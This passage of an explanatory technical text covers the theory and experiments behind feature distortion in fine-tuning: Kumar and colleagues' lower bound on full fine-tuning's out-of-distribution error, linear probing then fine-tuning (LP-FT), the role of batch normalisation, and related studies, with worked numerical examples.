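The general proof follows the same reasoning with $k$ features instead of one. Kumar and colleagues show that the network's rule $B^\top v$ can be within a small distance $\Delta$ of the ideal rule $w_*$ at some time $t$ only if the head started out well aligned with the ideal head.

Inputs outside the training span still have features $B_0 x$, which are nearly $B_* x$ because pretraining was good. The correct answer is $v_*^\top B_* x$ and the network's answer is $v^\top B_0 x$, so the two agree only if $v$ gives the same result as $v_*$ on these features. If the inputs outside the span can produce every possible combination of features, then $v$ must be close to $v_*$ for the answers to agree on all of them. The distance between $v$ and $v_*$ is at most $(\Delta + \epsilon\|v_*\|)/c$, where $c$ measures how fully the outside inputs cover the features.

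Next, suppose $v$ is close to $v_*$ and the rule as a whole is close to $w_*$. Then $B^\top v_*$ is close to $B^\top v$, which is close to $w_*$, which is close to $B_0^\top v_*$. So the length of $B^\top v_*$ must be close to its length at the start of fine-tuning. Making this step precise requires a limit on how large $B$ can get, which the conserved quantity provides. The number of features enters the final bound at this step.

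Lastly, multiply the conserved quantity by $v_*$ on both sides:

$$(v_0^\top v_*)^2 - \|B_0^\top v_*\|^2 = (v^\top v_*)^2 - \|B^\top v_*\|^2.$$

The two squared lengths nearly cancel by the previous step, and $v^\top v_*$ is nearly $v_*^\top v_*$, so $(v_0^\top v_*)^2$ must be nearly equal to $(v_*^\top v_*)^2$. A zero or random head almost never satisfies this, so the assumption that $\Delta$ is small must be false.

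If the head starts far from $v_*$, it must change a lot for the network to predict correctly outside the span of the training data. But a change that large alters the features inside the span so much that the network's predictions there are wrong. If the head changes less, the predictions outside the span are wrong.

The proof never uses the training answers $Y$, and both facts hold for any smooth training loss, not only the squared one.

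### The lower bound

Put together, these steps give a lower limit on the error of full fine-tuning on unfamiliar data:

$$\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_*\|)}{(1+\|w_*\|)^2} - \epsilon\right).$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $L_{\mathrm{ood}}$ is the average squared error on unfamiliar inputs, so the left side is the typical size of an error.
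- $\Sigma$ describes how the unfamiliar inputs are spread out, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is their average squared size in the direction where it is smallest. It is 1 if the inputs have the same unit spread in every direction.
- $R_0$ is the set of input directions that the pretrained features use, which is everything one can build by scaling and adding the rows of $B_0$. It has $k$ dimensions.
- $\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)$ is the largest principal angle between $R_0$ and the directions outside the training span.
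- $\varphi$ is the head alignment error, defined by $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_*)^2 - (v_*^\top v_*)^2|$. It is large when the initial head is far from the ideal one.
- $\|w_*\|$ is the length of the ideal rule, and $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features.

Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to planes and higher-dimensional sets. The cosine of the largest principal angle between $R_0$ and $S^\perp$ is the shortest length that a unit vector in $R_0$ can have after orthogonal projection onto $S^\perp$. If this cosine is 1, the pretrained features use only directions orthogonal to the training data. If it is 0, at least one combination of features depends only on directions inside the training span. The outside inputs then don't cover all the features, so the first step of the proof fails and the theorem gives no information.

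In the worked example, $R_0$ is the diagonal line, whose shadow on the second axis has length 0.707. With $v_0 = 0$, the head alignment error is $\varphi = 2$. Taking $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma) = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0$, the bound is

$$0.707 \times \frac{2}{(1 + 1.414)^2} = 0.243,$$

and the actual error is 0.375. The 0.243 is the value of the formula, not a strict guarantee, because Kumar and colleagues drop constant factors in the algebra. The theorem's form is right up to some constant.

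The formula can be much further from the true error than this. Kumar and colleagues suggest typical sizes of 10,000 input coordinates, a training span of 5,000 dimensions and 100 features. With these sizes, an ideal rule of length 1, perfect features, a zero head and a randomly oriented training span, the cosine is about 0.6 and the formula gives roughly 0.015. A network that always predicts zero has an error of 1. If the training inputs are spread evenly over their span, solving the equations approximately gives an actual error of about 0.2 for full fine-tuning. The bound therefore proves that the error isn't zero, but it isn't a usable estimate of its size.

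The factor $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ causes a similar problem for real data. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly equal, so photographs hardly vary in some directions. The formula would therefore give a number close to zero if applied to raw pixels.

The theorem also shows only that fine-tuning makes errors in *some* directions outside the span, not in all of them. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that one could replace the largest principal angle with the smallest, which they say would extend the result to every direction. Their proof strategy needs the largest angle because its first step must determine all $k$ weights of the head.

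### Why stopping early doesn't remove the error

The bound holds at every time $t$ because neither of the two facts behind it depends on how long training has run. So if the head starts badly aligned and the features are good enough, stopping full fine-tuning early cannot bring the error below the bound.

The error can still vary with the stopping time, as long as it never falls below the bound. That fits the average result in the experiments on real networks, where choosing a better stopping point helped full fine-tuning but didn't close its gap with linear probing.

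### What the head alignment error misses

Different starting heads show what $\varphi$ captures and what it doesn't. The table uses the same example with $w_* = (1, 1)$ and perfect features:

| Starting head $v_0$ | Final rule after full fine-tuning | Error | $\varphi$ | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.414 (ideal) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0.80) | 0.20 | 1.41 | 0.17 |
| 0 | (1, 0.625) | 0.375 | 2 | 0.24 |
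| 3 | (1, 2.08) | 1.08 | 3.74 | 0.45 |
| −1 | (1, −0.80) | 1.80 | 1.41 | 0.17 |
| −1.414 | (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row has the worst result and a bound of zero. With $v_0 = -1.414$, the conserved quantity is $v^2 - b^2 = 1.5$, so $v^2$ can't fall below 1.5 and the head can't become positive. Fine-tuning can fit the training input only by changing the feature's first weight from 0.707 to −0.707. The head returns to its starting value, which has the wrong sign, and the feature's second weight doesn't change, so the final rule has the wrong sign on the whole second axis.

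The formula misses this because $\varphi$ compares squares, and a head that points in exactly the opposite direction from the ideal one has the same square. With more than one feature, $\varphi$ also leaves out every part of the head at right angles to $v_*$. A zero bound is therefore no evidence that a head is safe.

The rows for −1 and −1.414 also show a different kind of failure from the row for 0. When the head starts at zero, fine-tuning gives the second coordinate too little weight. In this example, when the head starts below −0.707, fine-tuning reverses the feature on the training data but leaves it unchanged elsewhere. This is the clearest case in which the two sets of features need different heads.

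### Linear probing against full fine-tuning

To show that linear probing has lower error than fine-tuning, Kumar and colleagues needed an upper limit on linear probing's error as well as a lower limit on fine-tuning's. To get the upper limit, they assume that all the familiar data, not only the training examples, lie within the $m$ spanned dimensions, that $m$ is larger than $k$, and that there are at least $m$ training examples. They also assume that the ideal features are neither exactly inside the training span nor exactly outside it in any direction. A randomly chosen span satisfies this condition with probability 1.

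Under these conditions, the probe's typical error on unfamiliar data is at most a constant times $\epsilon$. If pretraining is perfect ($\epsilon = 0$), the probe recovers the ideal head from the familiar data and has zero error everywhere. With full fine-tuning from a random head, the error stays above some positive number even then. So as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the ratio of the probe's error to the fine-tuned network's error goes to 0.

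For training inputs that follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, they also give a threshold for how good the features must be. The allowed error shrinks as the number of features $k$ grows, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ with a further logarithmic factor. But the threshold includes an unspecified constant, so nobody can check whether a particular network meets it.

On familiar data, by contrast, full fine-tuning has zero error and linear probing has positive error if the pretrained features have any error, the training data span more directions than there are features, and fine-tuning converges to a local minimum of the loss. Linear probing keeps the features frozen and sets only $k$ weights, one per feature, so it generally can't fit more than $k$ directions, whereas fine-tuning can also adjust the features until everything fits.

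A slightly larger example shows both results at once. Suppose inputs have four coordinates, the ideal rule is $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, and pretraining has produced a single feature in the proportions 1 : 0.8 : 1 : 1, which is slightly wrong on the second coordinate. The training data consist of one example on each of the first two axes.

| Method | First two coefficients (familiar) | Last two coefficients (unfamiliar) |
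|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Linear probing | 1.10, 0.88 | 1.10, 1.10 |
| Full fine-tuning from a zero head | 1, 1 | 0.58, 0.58 |

The probe's fit is a compromise between the two training examples, and its error on the unfamiliar coordinates is about 0.1. Full fine-tuning corrects the faulty coordinate and fits both examples exactly, but its error on the unfamiliar coordinates is 0.42. The hypothesis is meant to explain this pattern of improvement on familiar data and loss on unfamiliar data.

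### How much depends on good features

The proof assumes that one set of features suits both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and that pretraining has nearly found it. The theorem becomes weaker as the pretrained features get further from that set, because the bound subtracts their error, $\epsilon$. Kumar and colleagues would have preferred $+\epsilon$, since worse features ought to mean worse results. They couldn't prove it because the errors from pretraining and fine-tuning can cancel out. They describe this as very unlikely, but don't prove that.

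With one feature, it is easy to construct a case where the errors from pretraining and fine-tuning partly cancel. In the two-coordinate example, the ideal feature points along the diagonal, at 45 degrees to the training axis. Suppose pretraining puts it at 60 degrees, which gives the second coordinate too much weight. Linear probing then learns the rule $(1, 1.73)$, and full fine-tuning from a zero head learns $(1, 0.81)$. Fine-tuning tends to underweight the second coordinate, which here corrects most of pretraining's mistake and leaves an error of 0.19 instead of 0.73. Fine-tuning beats the probe outside the training span whenever pretraining tilts the feature more than about 7 degrees too far toward the second coordinate.

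If pretraining errs the other way and puts the feature at 30 degrees, the errors from pretraining and fine-tuning add up. Linear probing reaches $(1, 0.58)$ and full fine-tuning reaches $(1, 0.42)$. The formula gives 0.036 for the feature at 60 degrees and a negative number for the one at 30 degrees, so it is uninformative in the second case even though full fine-tuning does worse there.

Cancellation is probably much less common with hundreds of features, whose errors point in many directions. Still, the example is consistent with the Living-17 result, where full fine-tuning beat the probe with the weaker MoCo-v1 features.

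The comparison between the two methods also requires a single set of features that suits both continents. If African hospitals look too different for that, there is no $B_*$ for the pretrained features to be close to.

### How much depends on a linear model

Real feature extractors aren't linear, and the unchanged-features result is the part of the theory that holds least well for them. In a deep network, the same weights process every image and affect its features in a complicated way. An update that reduces the error on images from an Ohio hospital can therefore change the features of any other image. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167, which is 89% as far.

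A linear model also can't learn a feature that isn't a weighted sum of its inputs. Boursier and Flammarion point out that analyses of linear models leave out the learning of new, task-specific features.

Even in a linear model, a prediction can have squared error and still give the right classification. Suppose the two-coordinate network only has to decide whether $x_1 + x_2$ is positive or negative. For the input $(0, 1)$, the fine-tuned rule $(1, 0.625)$ gives 0.625 instead of 1, but the sign is right. The rule gets the sign wrong only when the two coordinates nearly cancel, as in $(1, -1.3)$. If inputs point in every direction equally often, it misclassifies about 7% of them. The rule $(1, -1)$, which comes from a head that started at −1.414, misclassifies half. So the theorem proves that fine-tuning has an error in predicted *values*, and how much accuracy is lost depends on where the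 unfamiliar inputs fall. Kumar and colleagues list classification and deep nonlinear networks among the open questions in their slides on the paper.

Smooth gradient flow is also an idealisation. The unchanged-features result still holds for ordinary gradient descent at any learning rate, with or without momentum (which adds part of the previous step to each new one), because every update is still a combination of training inputs. It doesn't generally hold for optimisers like AdamW that rescale each weight's step separately, or with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step.

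The conserved quantity is more fragile. With ordinary steps it drifts, and *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that the drift grows in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the learning rate. That result assumes gradients of bounded size, which deep networks don't always have, but in experiments the drift was small. *Keep the Momentum* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2024) proves that linear networks trained with momentum generally have fewer conserved quantities unless they are sufficiently overparameterised. Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and are common in image models, have none when trained with momentum. The two layers remain coupled, since each layer's gradient still contains the other layer's weights, but the third step of the proof needs an exact equation that no longer holds with momentum.

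### How much depends on unseen directions and a random head

The proof requires only that test inputs have components outside the span of the training inputs, not that they come from a different continent, hospital or style of drawing. In the linear model, once fine-tuning fits its training data, test inputs that only rescale or mix the training inputs cause no loss, however unusual they might look to a person. For example, a test photograph could be twice as bright as a training photograph.

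When there are very few training examples, even new inputs from the familiar source lie partly outside the span of those examples, and Kumar and colleagues note that their lower bound then applies to familiar data too. Under a distribution shift, the bound can apply no matter how many training examples there are, because more pictures of the same kind may never cover the missing directions. In the linear theory, full fine-tuning's failure with little data and its failure under a shift are therefore the same problem.

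The last premise is that the head starts out badly aligned. A zero head is always badly aligned, and for a head drawn from a Gaussian distribution, Kumar and colleagues prove that $\varphi$ is very unlikely to be near zero, however large or small the random weights are. A head that matches good features has $\varphi = 0$, which is why it helps to train the head first. If the features are also perfect, the gradient is zero and full fine-tuning changes nothing.

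The size of the starting head also matters in a different linear model. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analysed networks in which each input coordinate has its own pair of weights, one in the first layer and one in the head. They reset the head to a fixed size after pretraining and derived which of the many rules that fit the training data perfectly fine-tuning selects. When the head is small, fine-tuning is biased toward rules that use the coordinates that mattered in pretraining, unless the first layer was too small relative to the head at the start of pretraining. As the head gets larger, this bias fades, and fine-tuning eventually behaves as if pretraining had never happened.

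Their model has no separate source of unfamiliar data, but it evaluates the learned rule on all coordinates, including directions that the training examples don't constrain. It supports the idea that an arbitrary new head can waste what pretraining learned. It also suggests that a small starting head wastes less than a large one, which $\varphi$ alone doesn't capture. In the table above, a starting head of −1 does far more damage than one of 0, though its $\varphi$ is smaller.

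The theorem is of little use when the head isn't new, as in the experiments by Hwang and colleagues, because $\varphi$ may then be small and the bound nearly vacuous.

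## Does training the head first repair the loss?

In the 2022 theorem, the loss on unfamiliar data comes from a badly aligned starting head, so Kumar and colleagues recommend training the head alone before fine-tuning the whole network. They call this LP-FT (linear probing then full fine-tuning).

### The procedure

1. Run every training image through the frozen feature extractor and fit a linear classifier to the resulting features. Kumar and colleagues used logistic regression, tuned in the same way as their linear probes.
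2. Copy the classifier's weights into the head.
3. Fine-tune the whole network from there, choosing the learning rate and stopping point as for ordinary full fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning after training the head usually works best with a lower learning rate than ordinary full fine-tuning. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues tried rates from 0.00001 to 0.0001, one-tenth of the rates they used without a trained head.

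LP-FT takes about as much compute as full fine-tuning, because fitting the head is fast. The ImageNet comparison matched the two methods at ten passes through the data, and LP-FT trained the head for the first five and the whole network for the last five.

### What the guarantee covers

The 2022 paper's only theoretical result about LP-FT uses the same two-layer linear network as its main theorem and assumes perfect pretrained features. The probe is then already correct on every input, so the gradient is zero during the fine-tuning stage and the weights don't change.

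This guarantee is narrow, since a linear probe alone would do just as well. Kumar and colleagues call it a "first cut result". They could not find an upper limit on LP-FT's error when the features are imperfect. The conserved quantity shows that a badly aligned head leads to errors, but not that a well-aligned head prevents them.

The earlier four-coordinate example shows what can happen with imperfect features. The ideal rule is $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, but the feature is slightly wrong on the second coordinate, and the probe learns $(1.10, 0.88, 1.10, 1.10)$. Fine-tuning from the probe's head changes the rule to $(1, 1, 1.10, 1.10)$. This fixes both familiar coordinates and leaves an error of about 0.1 on the unfamiliar ones, compared with 0.42 for full fine-tuning from a zero head. The head hardly changes, from 2.094 to 2.095.

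LP-FT does worse than full fine-tuning in the two-coordinate example where pretraining tilts the feature to 60 degrees. The probe fits the only training input exactly, so fine-tuning has no error to reduce and LP-FT keeps the probe's rule of $(1, 1.73)$. Full fine-tuning from a zero head reaches $(1, 0.81)$, which is closer to the ideal $(1, 1)$. In both examples LP-FT has the same error as the probe on unfamiliar inputs, so it can only be as good there as the pretrained features.

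Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, extended the theory to federated learning, where many clients (hospitals, for example) train one shared model without pooling their data. Each client then fine-tunes the shared model on its own data, and the other clients' data serve as the unfamiliar data. In their linear model, all the clients share perfect features but need slightly different heads. They prove that after one gradient step, LP-FT's average error over all clients is no higher than full fine-tuning's. When the clients' inputs also differ, the proof requires the heads to be similar enough.

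The theorem can't be right for every learning rate, though. With a tiny rate, one step of full fine-tuning leaves the shared model almost unchanged, whereas LP-FT refits the head completely to one client. Let $\lambda$ be the distance from the shared head to each client's ideal head. With ten clients, the average error here is $0.5\lambda^2$ for the shared model and $0.9\lambda^2$ for the refitted one. LP-FT has the lower error only if the single step of full fine-tuning is large enough to overshoot. The theory behind LP-FT is therefore still limited, and most of the evidence for it is experimental.

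### The 2022 results

In ten tests by Kumar and colleagues, LP-FT had the highest average accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar images. On familiar images it averaged 85.7%, 0.6 points more than full fine-tuning and 2.8 more than linear probing. On unfamiliar images it averaged 68.9%, 9.6 points more than full fine-tuning and 2.7 more than linear probing.

| Training data → unfamiliar test data | Familiar: LP-FT (%) | Lead over FT | Lead over LP | Unfamiliar: LP-FT (%) | Lead over FT | Lead over LP |
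|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL | 97.5 | +0.2 | +5.7 | 90.7 | +8.3 | +5.6 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1 | 97.5 | +0.2 | +5.7 | 93.5 | +1.2 | +10.8 |
| Entity-30 | 93.7 | +0.1 | +3.1 | 62.3 | +1.6 | −0.9 |
| Living-17 | 97.8 | +0.7 | +1.3 | 82.6 | +4.8 | +0.4 |
| DomainNet | 91.6 | +7.1 | +2.2 | 80.7 | +25.2 | +1.0 |
| Satellite images | 51.8 | −4.7 | +2.7 | 36.8 | +4.8 | +0.2 |
| ImageNet → four test sets (average) | 81.7 | 0.0 | +2.0 | about 60.5 | about +12.5 | about +2.5 |

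LP-FT beat full fine-tuning on all ten unfamiliar sets, including CIFAR-10.1, where the probe had done much worse than full fine-tuning. It beat the probe less consistently. Its lead over the probe, summed across the ten sets, is 27 points. The two CIFAR-10 test sets account for 16 of these, and the four ImageNet sets for most of the rest. On the other four sets, LP-FT and the probe are practically tied on unfamiliar images, but LP-FT is still useful because it is more accurate on familiar ones.

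The probe slightly beats LP-FT on only one unfamiliar set, Entity-30, and the difference is within the error bars. The satellite images are a clearer exception. On North American images, LP-FT recovered only 2.7 of the 7.4 points between the probe and full fine-tuning, perhaps again because the satellite features weren't good enough.

LP-FT also fell short of the probe on Living-17 when both started from CLIP weights. With the CLIP ResNet-50, it got 77.0% on unfamiliar animals, closing 86% of the gap between full fine-tuning and the probe. With the CLIP vision transformer, it got 86.1%, closing 75% of the gap. In both cases, LP-FT was the most accurate method on familiar animals. Part of the shortfall came from when training stopped. When unfamiliar images were used to tune the vision transformer, LP-FT got 87.9% and the probe got 88.3%, a difference within the noise.

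LP-FT also changed the features far less, as the theory predicts. On Living-17, the features of familiar images moved by 0.0011 on average, compared with 0.0188 under full fine-tuning. Across the five datasets measured, the reduction for familiar images ranged from about 9-fold on the satellite images to about 1,000-fold on DomainNet.

### Other ways to limit distortion

If distortion comes from a head that learns too slowly or features that move too far, other methods should help too. Kumar and colleagues tried three on Living-17, starting from MoCo-v2:

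| Method | Familiar (%) | Unfamiliar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 97.1 | 77.7 |
| Penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights | 97.1 | 80.0 |
| Learning rate ten times higher for the head | 97.2 | 80.4 |
| Side-tuning | 95.5 | 81.0 |
| Linear probing | 96.5 | 82.2 |
| LP-FT | 97.8 | 82.6 |

Side-tuning freezes the pretrained network, trains a second network beside it, and adds their features together. It was less accurate on familiar images, possibly because the second network started from random weights and had only about 40,000 images to learn from.

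All three alternatives improved on full fine-tuning, which supports the idea that limiting distortion helps, but none matched the plain probe on unfamiliar animals. More hyperparameter tuning doesn't explain LP-FT's lead, since LP-FT had six combinations of settings to choose from and the penalty method had 30. But these results come from one dataset and one pretrained network.

Chen and colleagues ran a broader comparison in federated learning, where the head has already had some training before any client fine-tunes. They tested each client's fine-tuned model on the other clients' data. Average accuracy over six datasets was 53.2% for full fine-tuning, 58.8% for a method that updates only the most relevant weights, 61.5% for fine-tuning with a penalty on moving away from the shared weights, and 63.7% for LP-FT. LP-FT was the most accurate on all six datasets, but the penalty alone achieved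 about four fifths of LP-FT's average improvement over full fine-tuning.

Training the head first (LP-FT) did little for accuracy on other clients' data when the clients had very different mixes of categories. Chen and colleagues split CIFAR-10 among 20 such clients. LP-FT got 90.2% on a client's own data but 17.7% on the other clients' data, where full fine-tuning got 16.7%. A head fitted to a client that has mostly cats and trucks will presumably be biased towards those categories, and a better starting point for the features can't fix that.

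Kumar and colleagues also mention a remedy from concurrent work, which averages the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned networks.

### Can the head be trained too well?

Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to Prepare Your Task Head for Finetuning*, object that a fully trained head leaves almost no training signal to change the features. Kumar and colleagues want to preserve them because they assume the features are already close to ideal. Ren and colleagues consider the more common case where the features are decent but could be improved.

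They write the change in the features of image $j$ during one small step of gradient descent as

$$z_{t+1}^{(j)} - z_t^{(j)} \approx \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa_t^{(j,n)}\,\bigl(\nabla_z q_t^{(n)}\bigr)^\top \bigl(e_{y_n} - p_t^{(n)}\bigr).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $N$ is the number of training images. The factor $\kappa$ measures how much an update for image $n$ moves the features of image $j$. The middle factor describes how the head's outputs respond to the features, and for a linear head it is the head's weights. The last factor is the difference between the correct answer ($e$, with a 1 for the right category and 0 elsewhere) and the predicted probabilities $p$. Ren and colleagues define the initial "energy" as the average size of this difference at the start of fine-tuning, and show that the average movement of the features is at most a constant times this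 energy.

With ten categories, an untrained head that gives each one a probability of 0.1 has an energy of 0.95. A trained head that gives the right category 0.99 and splits the rest evenly among the others has an energy of about 0.01, roughly 90 times less.

The bound is loose, and it assumes that $\kappa$ hardly changes during fine-tuning. Because it is only an upper bound, the features may move little even when the energy is high. Ren and colleagues say that their analysis gives no theoretical guarantee, and that the energy rarely reaches zero in practice, so LP-FT almost never freezes the features completely.

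Ren and colleagues also analysed the two-layer linear network with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a first-order approximation that treats a network as linear in its weights near their starting values. The longer the head trains first, the less the features move in total. But the overlap between the old and new features rises and then falls, peaking when the head predicts exactly half of each target. They conclude that a partly trained head stretches the features roughly along their original directions, which can separate the categories better without rearranging everything. With an untrained head, the features change less predictably.

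A small experiment on handwritten digits supports this. Seven copies of a network were fine-tuned after different amounts of head training, and every head was then combined with every feature extractor. Extractors from runs with little or no head training worked badly with heads from other runs, while those from runs with longer head training were largely interchangeable.

They then trained the head on real tasks for between 0 and 200 passes through the data, and fine-tuned to convergence each time. The "best length" column shows test accuracy for the number of passes that did best on validation data.

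| Task | Pretraining | Head's training accuracy (%) | No head training (%) | 200 passes (%) | Best length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | ImageNet, no labels | 59.7 | 77.0 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
| Flowers | ImageNet, labels | 85.8 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| Flowers | CIFAR-10, labels | 7.0 | 60.7 | 44.0 | 63.7 |
| STL | ImageNet, no labels | 91.9 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 96.8 |
| STL | ImageNet, labels | 96.3 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
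| STL | CIFAR-10, labels | 75.2 | 86.8 | 84.8 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, no labels | 56.4 | 80.4 | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, labels | 62.7 | 84.7 | 84.3 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, labels | 11.7 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 66.0 |
| Toxic molecules | Other molecules | 79.1 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 83.3 |

Training the head for 200 passes was worse than not training it at all in six of the ten cases. An intermediate length was best in every case, though the best result from a sweep that includes both extremes has a built-in advantage over either one. For the six ImageNet networks, stopping earlier was better than training for 200 passes by only 0.7 points on average.

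The largest gain doesn't fit the energy explanation well. On Flowers, with a network pretrained on CIFAR-10, the head's training accuracy was only 7%, which left plenty of error for fine-tuning to reduce. Yet fine-tuning from that head was 17 points worse than from a random one. Something else must have gone wrong. Perhaps a head fitted to unsuitable features pushes those features in an unhelpful direction.

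A test with softened labels isolates the energy better. Ren and colleagues trained the head to give the right category slightly less than full probability, then fine-tuned with ordinary labels, which guarantees some leftover error even after long head training. On STL, accuracy rose from 97.6% to 97.9% for a network pretrained with labels, and from 93.9% to 94.3% for one pretrained without. When they softened the labels in both stages, which removes the leftover error, the improvement mostly disappeared. When they softened the labels only during fine-tuning, the features moved further than before, but accuracy fell to 97.0% and 93.2%. The effects are small but in the direction the theory predicts, and they show that accuracy depends on which way the features move as well as how far.

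More feature adaptation doesn't always improve accuracy. On a set of sketches, a two-layer head reached 95% training accuracy, compared with 78% for a linear head. With the two-layer head, the features moved less and final accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.8%. At the other extreme, on crude line drawings, Ren and colleagues replaced the last three blocks of the pretrained network with random weights and treated those blocks as part of the head, which raised accuracy from 59.7% to 68.1%.

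All of these test images come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, so the objection concerns accuracy on familiar data. The experiments don't show whether a shorter head stage would make the model lose accuracy on unfamiliar data again. The 2022 CIFAR-10 results suggest that improving accuracy on familiar data needn't conflict with improving it on unfamiliar data. The fine-tuning stage beat the probe by 5.7 points on familiar images and by 5.6 on the unfamiliar STL images, even though it began from a head trained to convergence.

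### Changes that don't come from the head

ResNets contain batch-normalisation layers, which can change the features no matter how well the head is trained. Each layer subtracts a mean from its inputs, divides by a standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. It uses the mean and variance of the current small batch of images during training, and running averages stored from training at test time. Gradient descent doesn't update these averages. They move toward the new data's mean and variance whenever the network processes that data in training mode, even at a learning rate of zero.

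Suppose a normalization layer has a stored mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scale and shift leave values unchanged. An input of 6 comes out as 6. If the layer instead uses the new images' mean of 2 and standard deviation of 4, the same input comes out as $(6 - 2)/4 = 1$. The linear network in the 2022 proof has no normalization layers.

These statistics depend heavily on the data. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (2016), a simple classifier used only the means and variances inside a network to tell, almost perfectly, which of two photo collections a batch came from. In *Key Design Choices for Double-Transfer in Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023), which tests networks on new kinds of images, fine-tuned networks with batch normalisation did much worse than linear probes on some pairs of training and test data. Networks with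 layer normalisation, which rescales each image on its own and stores no averages, were more stable.

Ha, Jeong and Lee (2023) point out in *Domain-Aware Fine-Tuning* that LP-FT freezes batch normalisation's stored averages during its fine-tuning stage, whereas ordinary full fine-tuning lets them change. So on ResNets the two methods differ in how they treat these averages as well as in how they train the head, and some of the improvement attributed to the head may come from freezing the averages.

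Their alternative is to convert the layers before fine-tuning. They compute the mean $M_t$ and variance $\Sigma_t$ of the new training data at each layer and adjust the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ to compensate:

$$\gamma_t = \gamma_s\sqrt{\frac{\Sigma_t+\epsilon}{\Sigma_s+\epsilon}}, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_s + \gamma_s\,\frac{M_t - M_s}{\sqrt{\Sigma_s+\epsilon}}.$$

The subscript $s$ marks the pretrained values, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, the new scale is 4 and the new shift is 2, so the input of 6 gives $4 \times 1 + 2 = 6$ again. The layer now normalizes with the new data's statistics but initially gives the same output as before.

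Applying this conversion to full fine-tuning, with no head training, shows how much batch normalisation matters. Ha and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL:

| Pretraining | FT (%) | FT with conversion (%) | LP-FT (%) | Share of the gap closed by conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.5 | 81.5 | 87.0 | 68% |
| MoCo-v2 | 81.2 | 84.1 | 90.8 | 30% |
| SwAV | 88.3 | 89.0 | 91.4 | 23% |

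Batch normalisation therefore accounts for some of the loss, and for most of it in the CLIP network. It can't account for all of the loss, because vision transformers use layer normalisation instead, and LP-FT still recovered most of the loss when Kumar and colleagues tested one on Living-17.

According to Ha and colleagues, freezing the averages can make gradients explode unless the learning rate is very small, so the head hardly changes after the probing stage and never adjusts to the new features. On Cityscapes, where a network labels every pixel of a street scene, LP-FT scored 66.4, against 65.7 for the probe and 74.4 for full fine-tuning. On the satellite images, starting from the same kind of pretrained network that Kumar and colleagues used, LP-FT was less accurate than full fine-tuning on both familiar images (55.2% against 60.7%) and unfamiliar ones (38.5% against 41.0%). Across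 three pretrained networks and six unfamiliar test sets, LP-FT beat full fine-tuning in 13 of 18 comparisons, including all six with CLIP.

### One stage instead of two

The length of head training matters less if the head and the features train together at very different speeds. Ha and colleagues start with the head's weights at zero, so that the features get almost no gradient at first, and tune separate learning rates for the head and the feature extractor. Combined with batch-normalisation conversion, this method was the most accurate in all 15 of their comparisons on familiar data and in 16 of 18 on unfamiliar data.

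Separate learning rates alone were less reliable. Without the conversion, the single-stage method got 73.1% on STL with CLIP weights, while LP-FT got 87.0%. With the other two networks, it was within two points of LP-FT.

Boursier and Flammarion study the limiting case, two-timescale training, in which the head trains infinitely faster than the layers below it. They also identify a drawback of training the head to convergence on frozen features. If the task needs a feature that pretraining never produced, this training first distorts the head's weights on the existing features to compensate for the missing one.

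Nobody has a rule for how long to train the head in LP-FT. Longer training tends to enlarge the head's weights, which matters in language models. Ren and colleagues recommend trying several lengths and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy. That is sensible if the model will be used on familiar data, but accuracy on validation images from North America can't show which length works best on images from Africa.

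## Are the features damaged, or does the head misread them?

LP-FT keeps the features closer to their pretrained values, and accuracy on unfamiliar data usually rises. Two explanations fit that result equally well, and people often merge them under the name "feature distortion". Fine-tuning might destroy useful features, so that no head can recover the information that distinguished an African hospital from an African school. Or it might keep that information but rearrange it differently for African and North American images, so that a single head can't classify both accurately.

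The answer affects how to fix a failing model. If the features have lost the information, the fix is to go back to the pretrained weights and fine-tune more gently. If they haven't, training a new head on a small set of labelled African images might be enough.

### What each claim predicts

Only inconsistency follows from the linear model that Kumar and colleagues analysed, because fine-tuning there leaves the features outside the training span intact.

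Even in that model the two claims overlap, because most unfamiliar inputs lie partly inside the span. In the worked example, fine-tuning turns the feature (0.707, 0.707) into (1.132, 0.707), and no multiple of the new feature equals the correct rule, $x_1 + x_2$. Fitting the best possible new head to inputs spread evenly over both coordinates reduces the error only from 0.375 to 0.32, while the same procedure on the pretrained feature gives no error. A network with a single feature is an extreme case, though, because a head with 2,048 features to combine has many more ways to fit both kinds of input.

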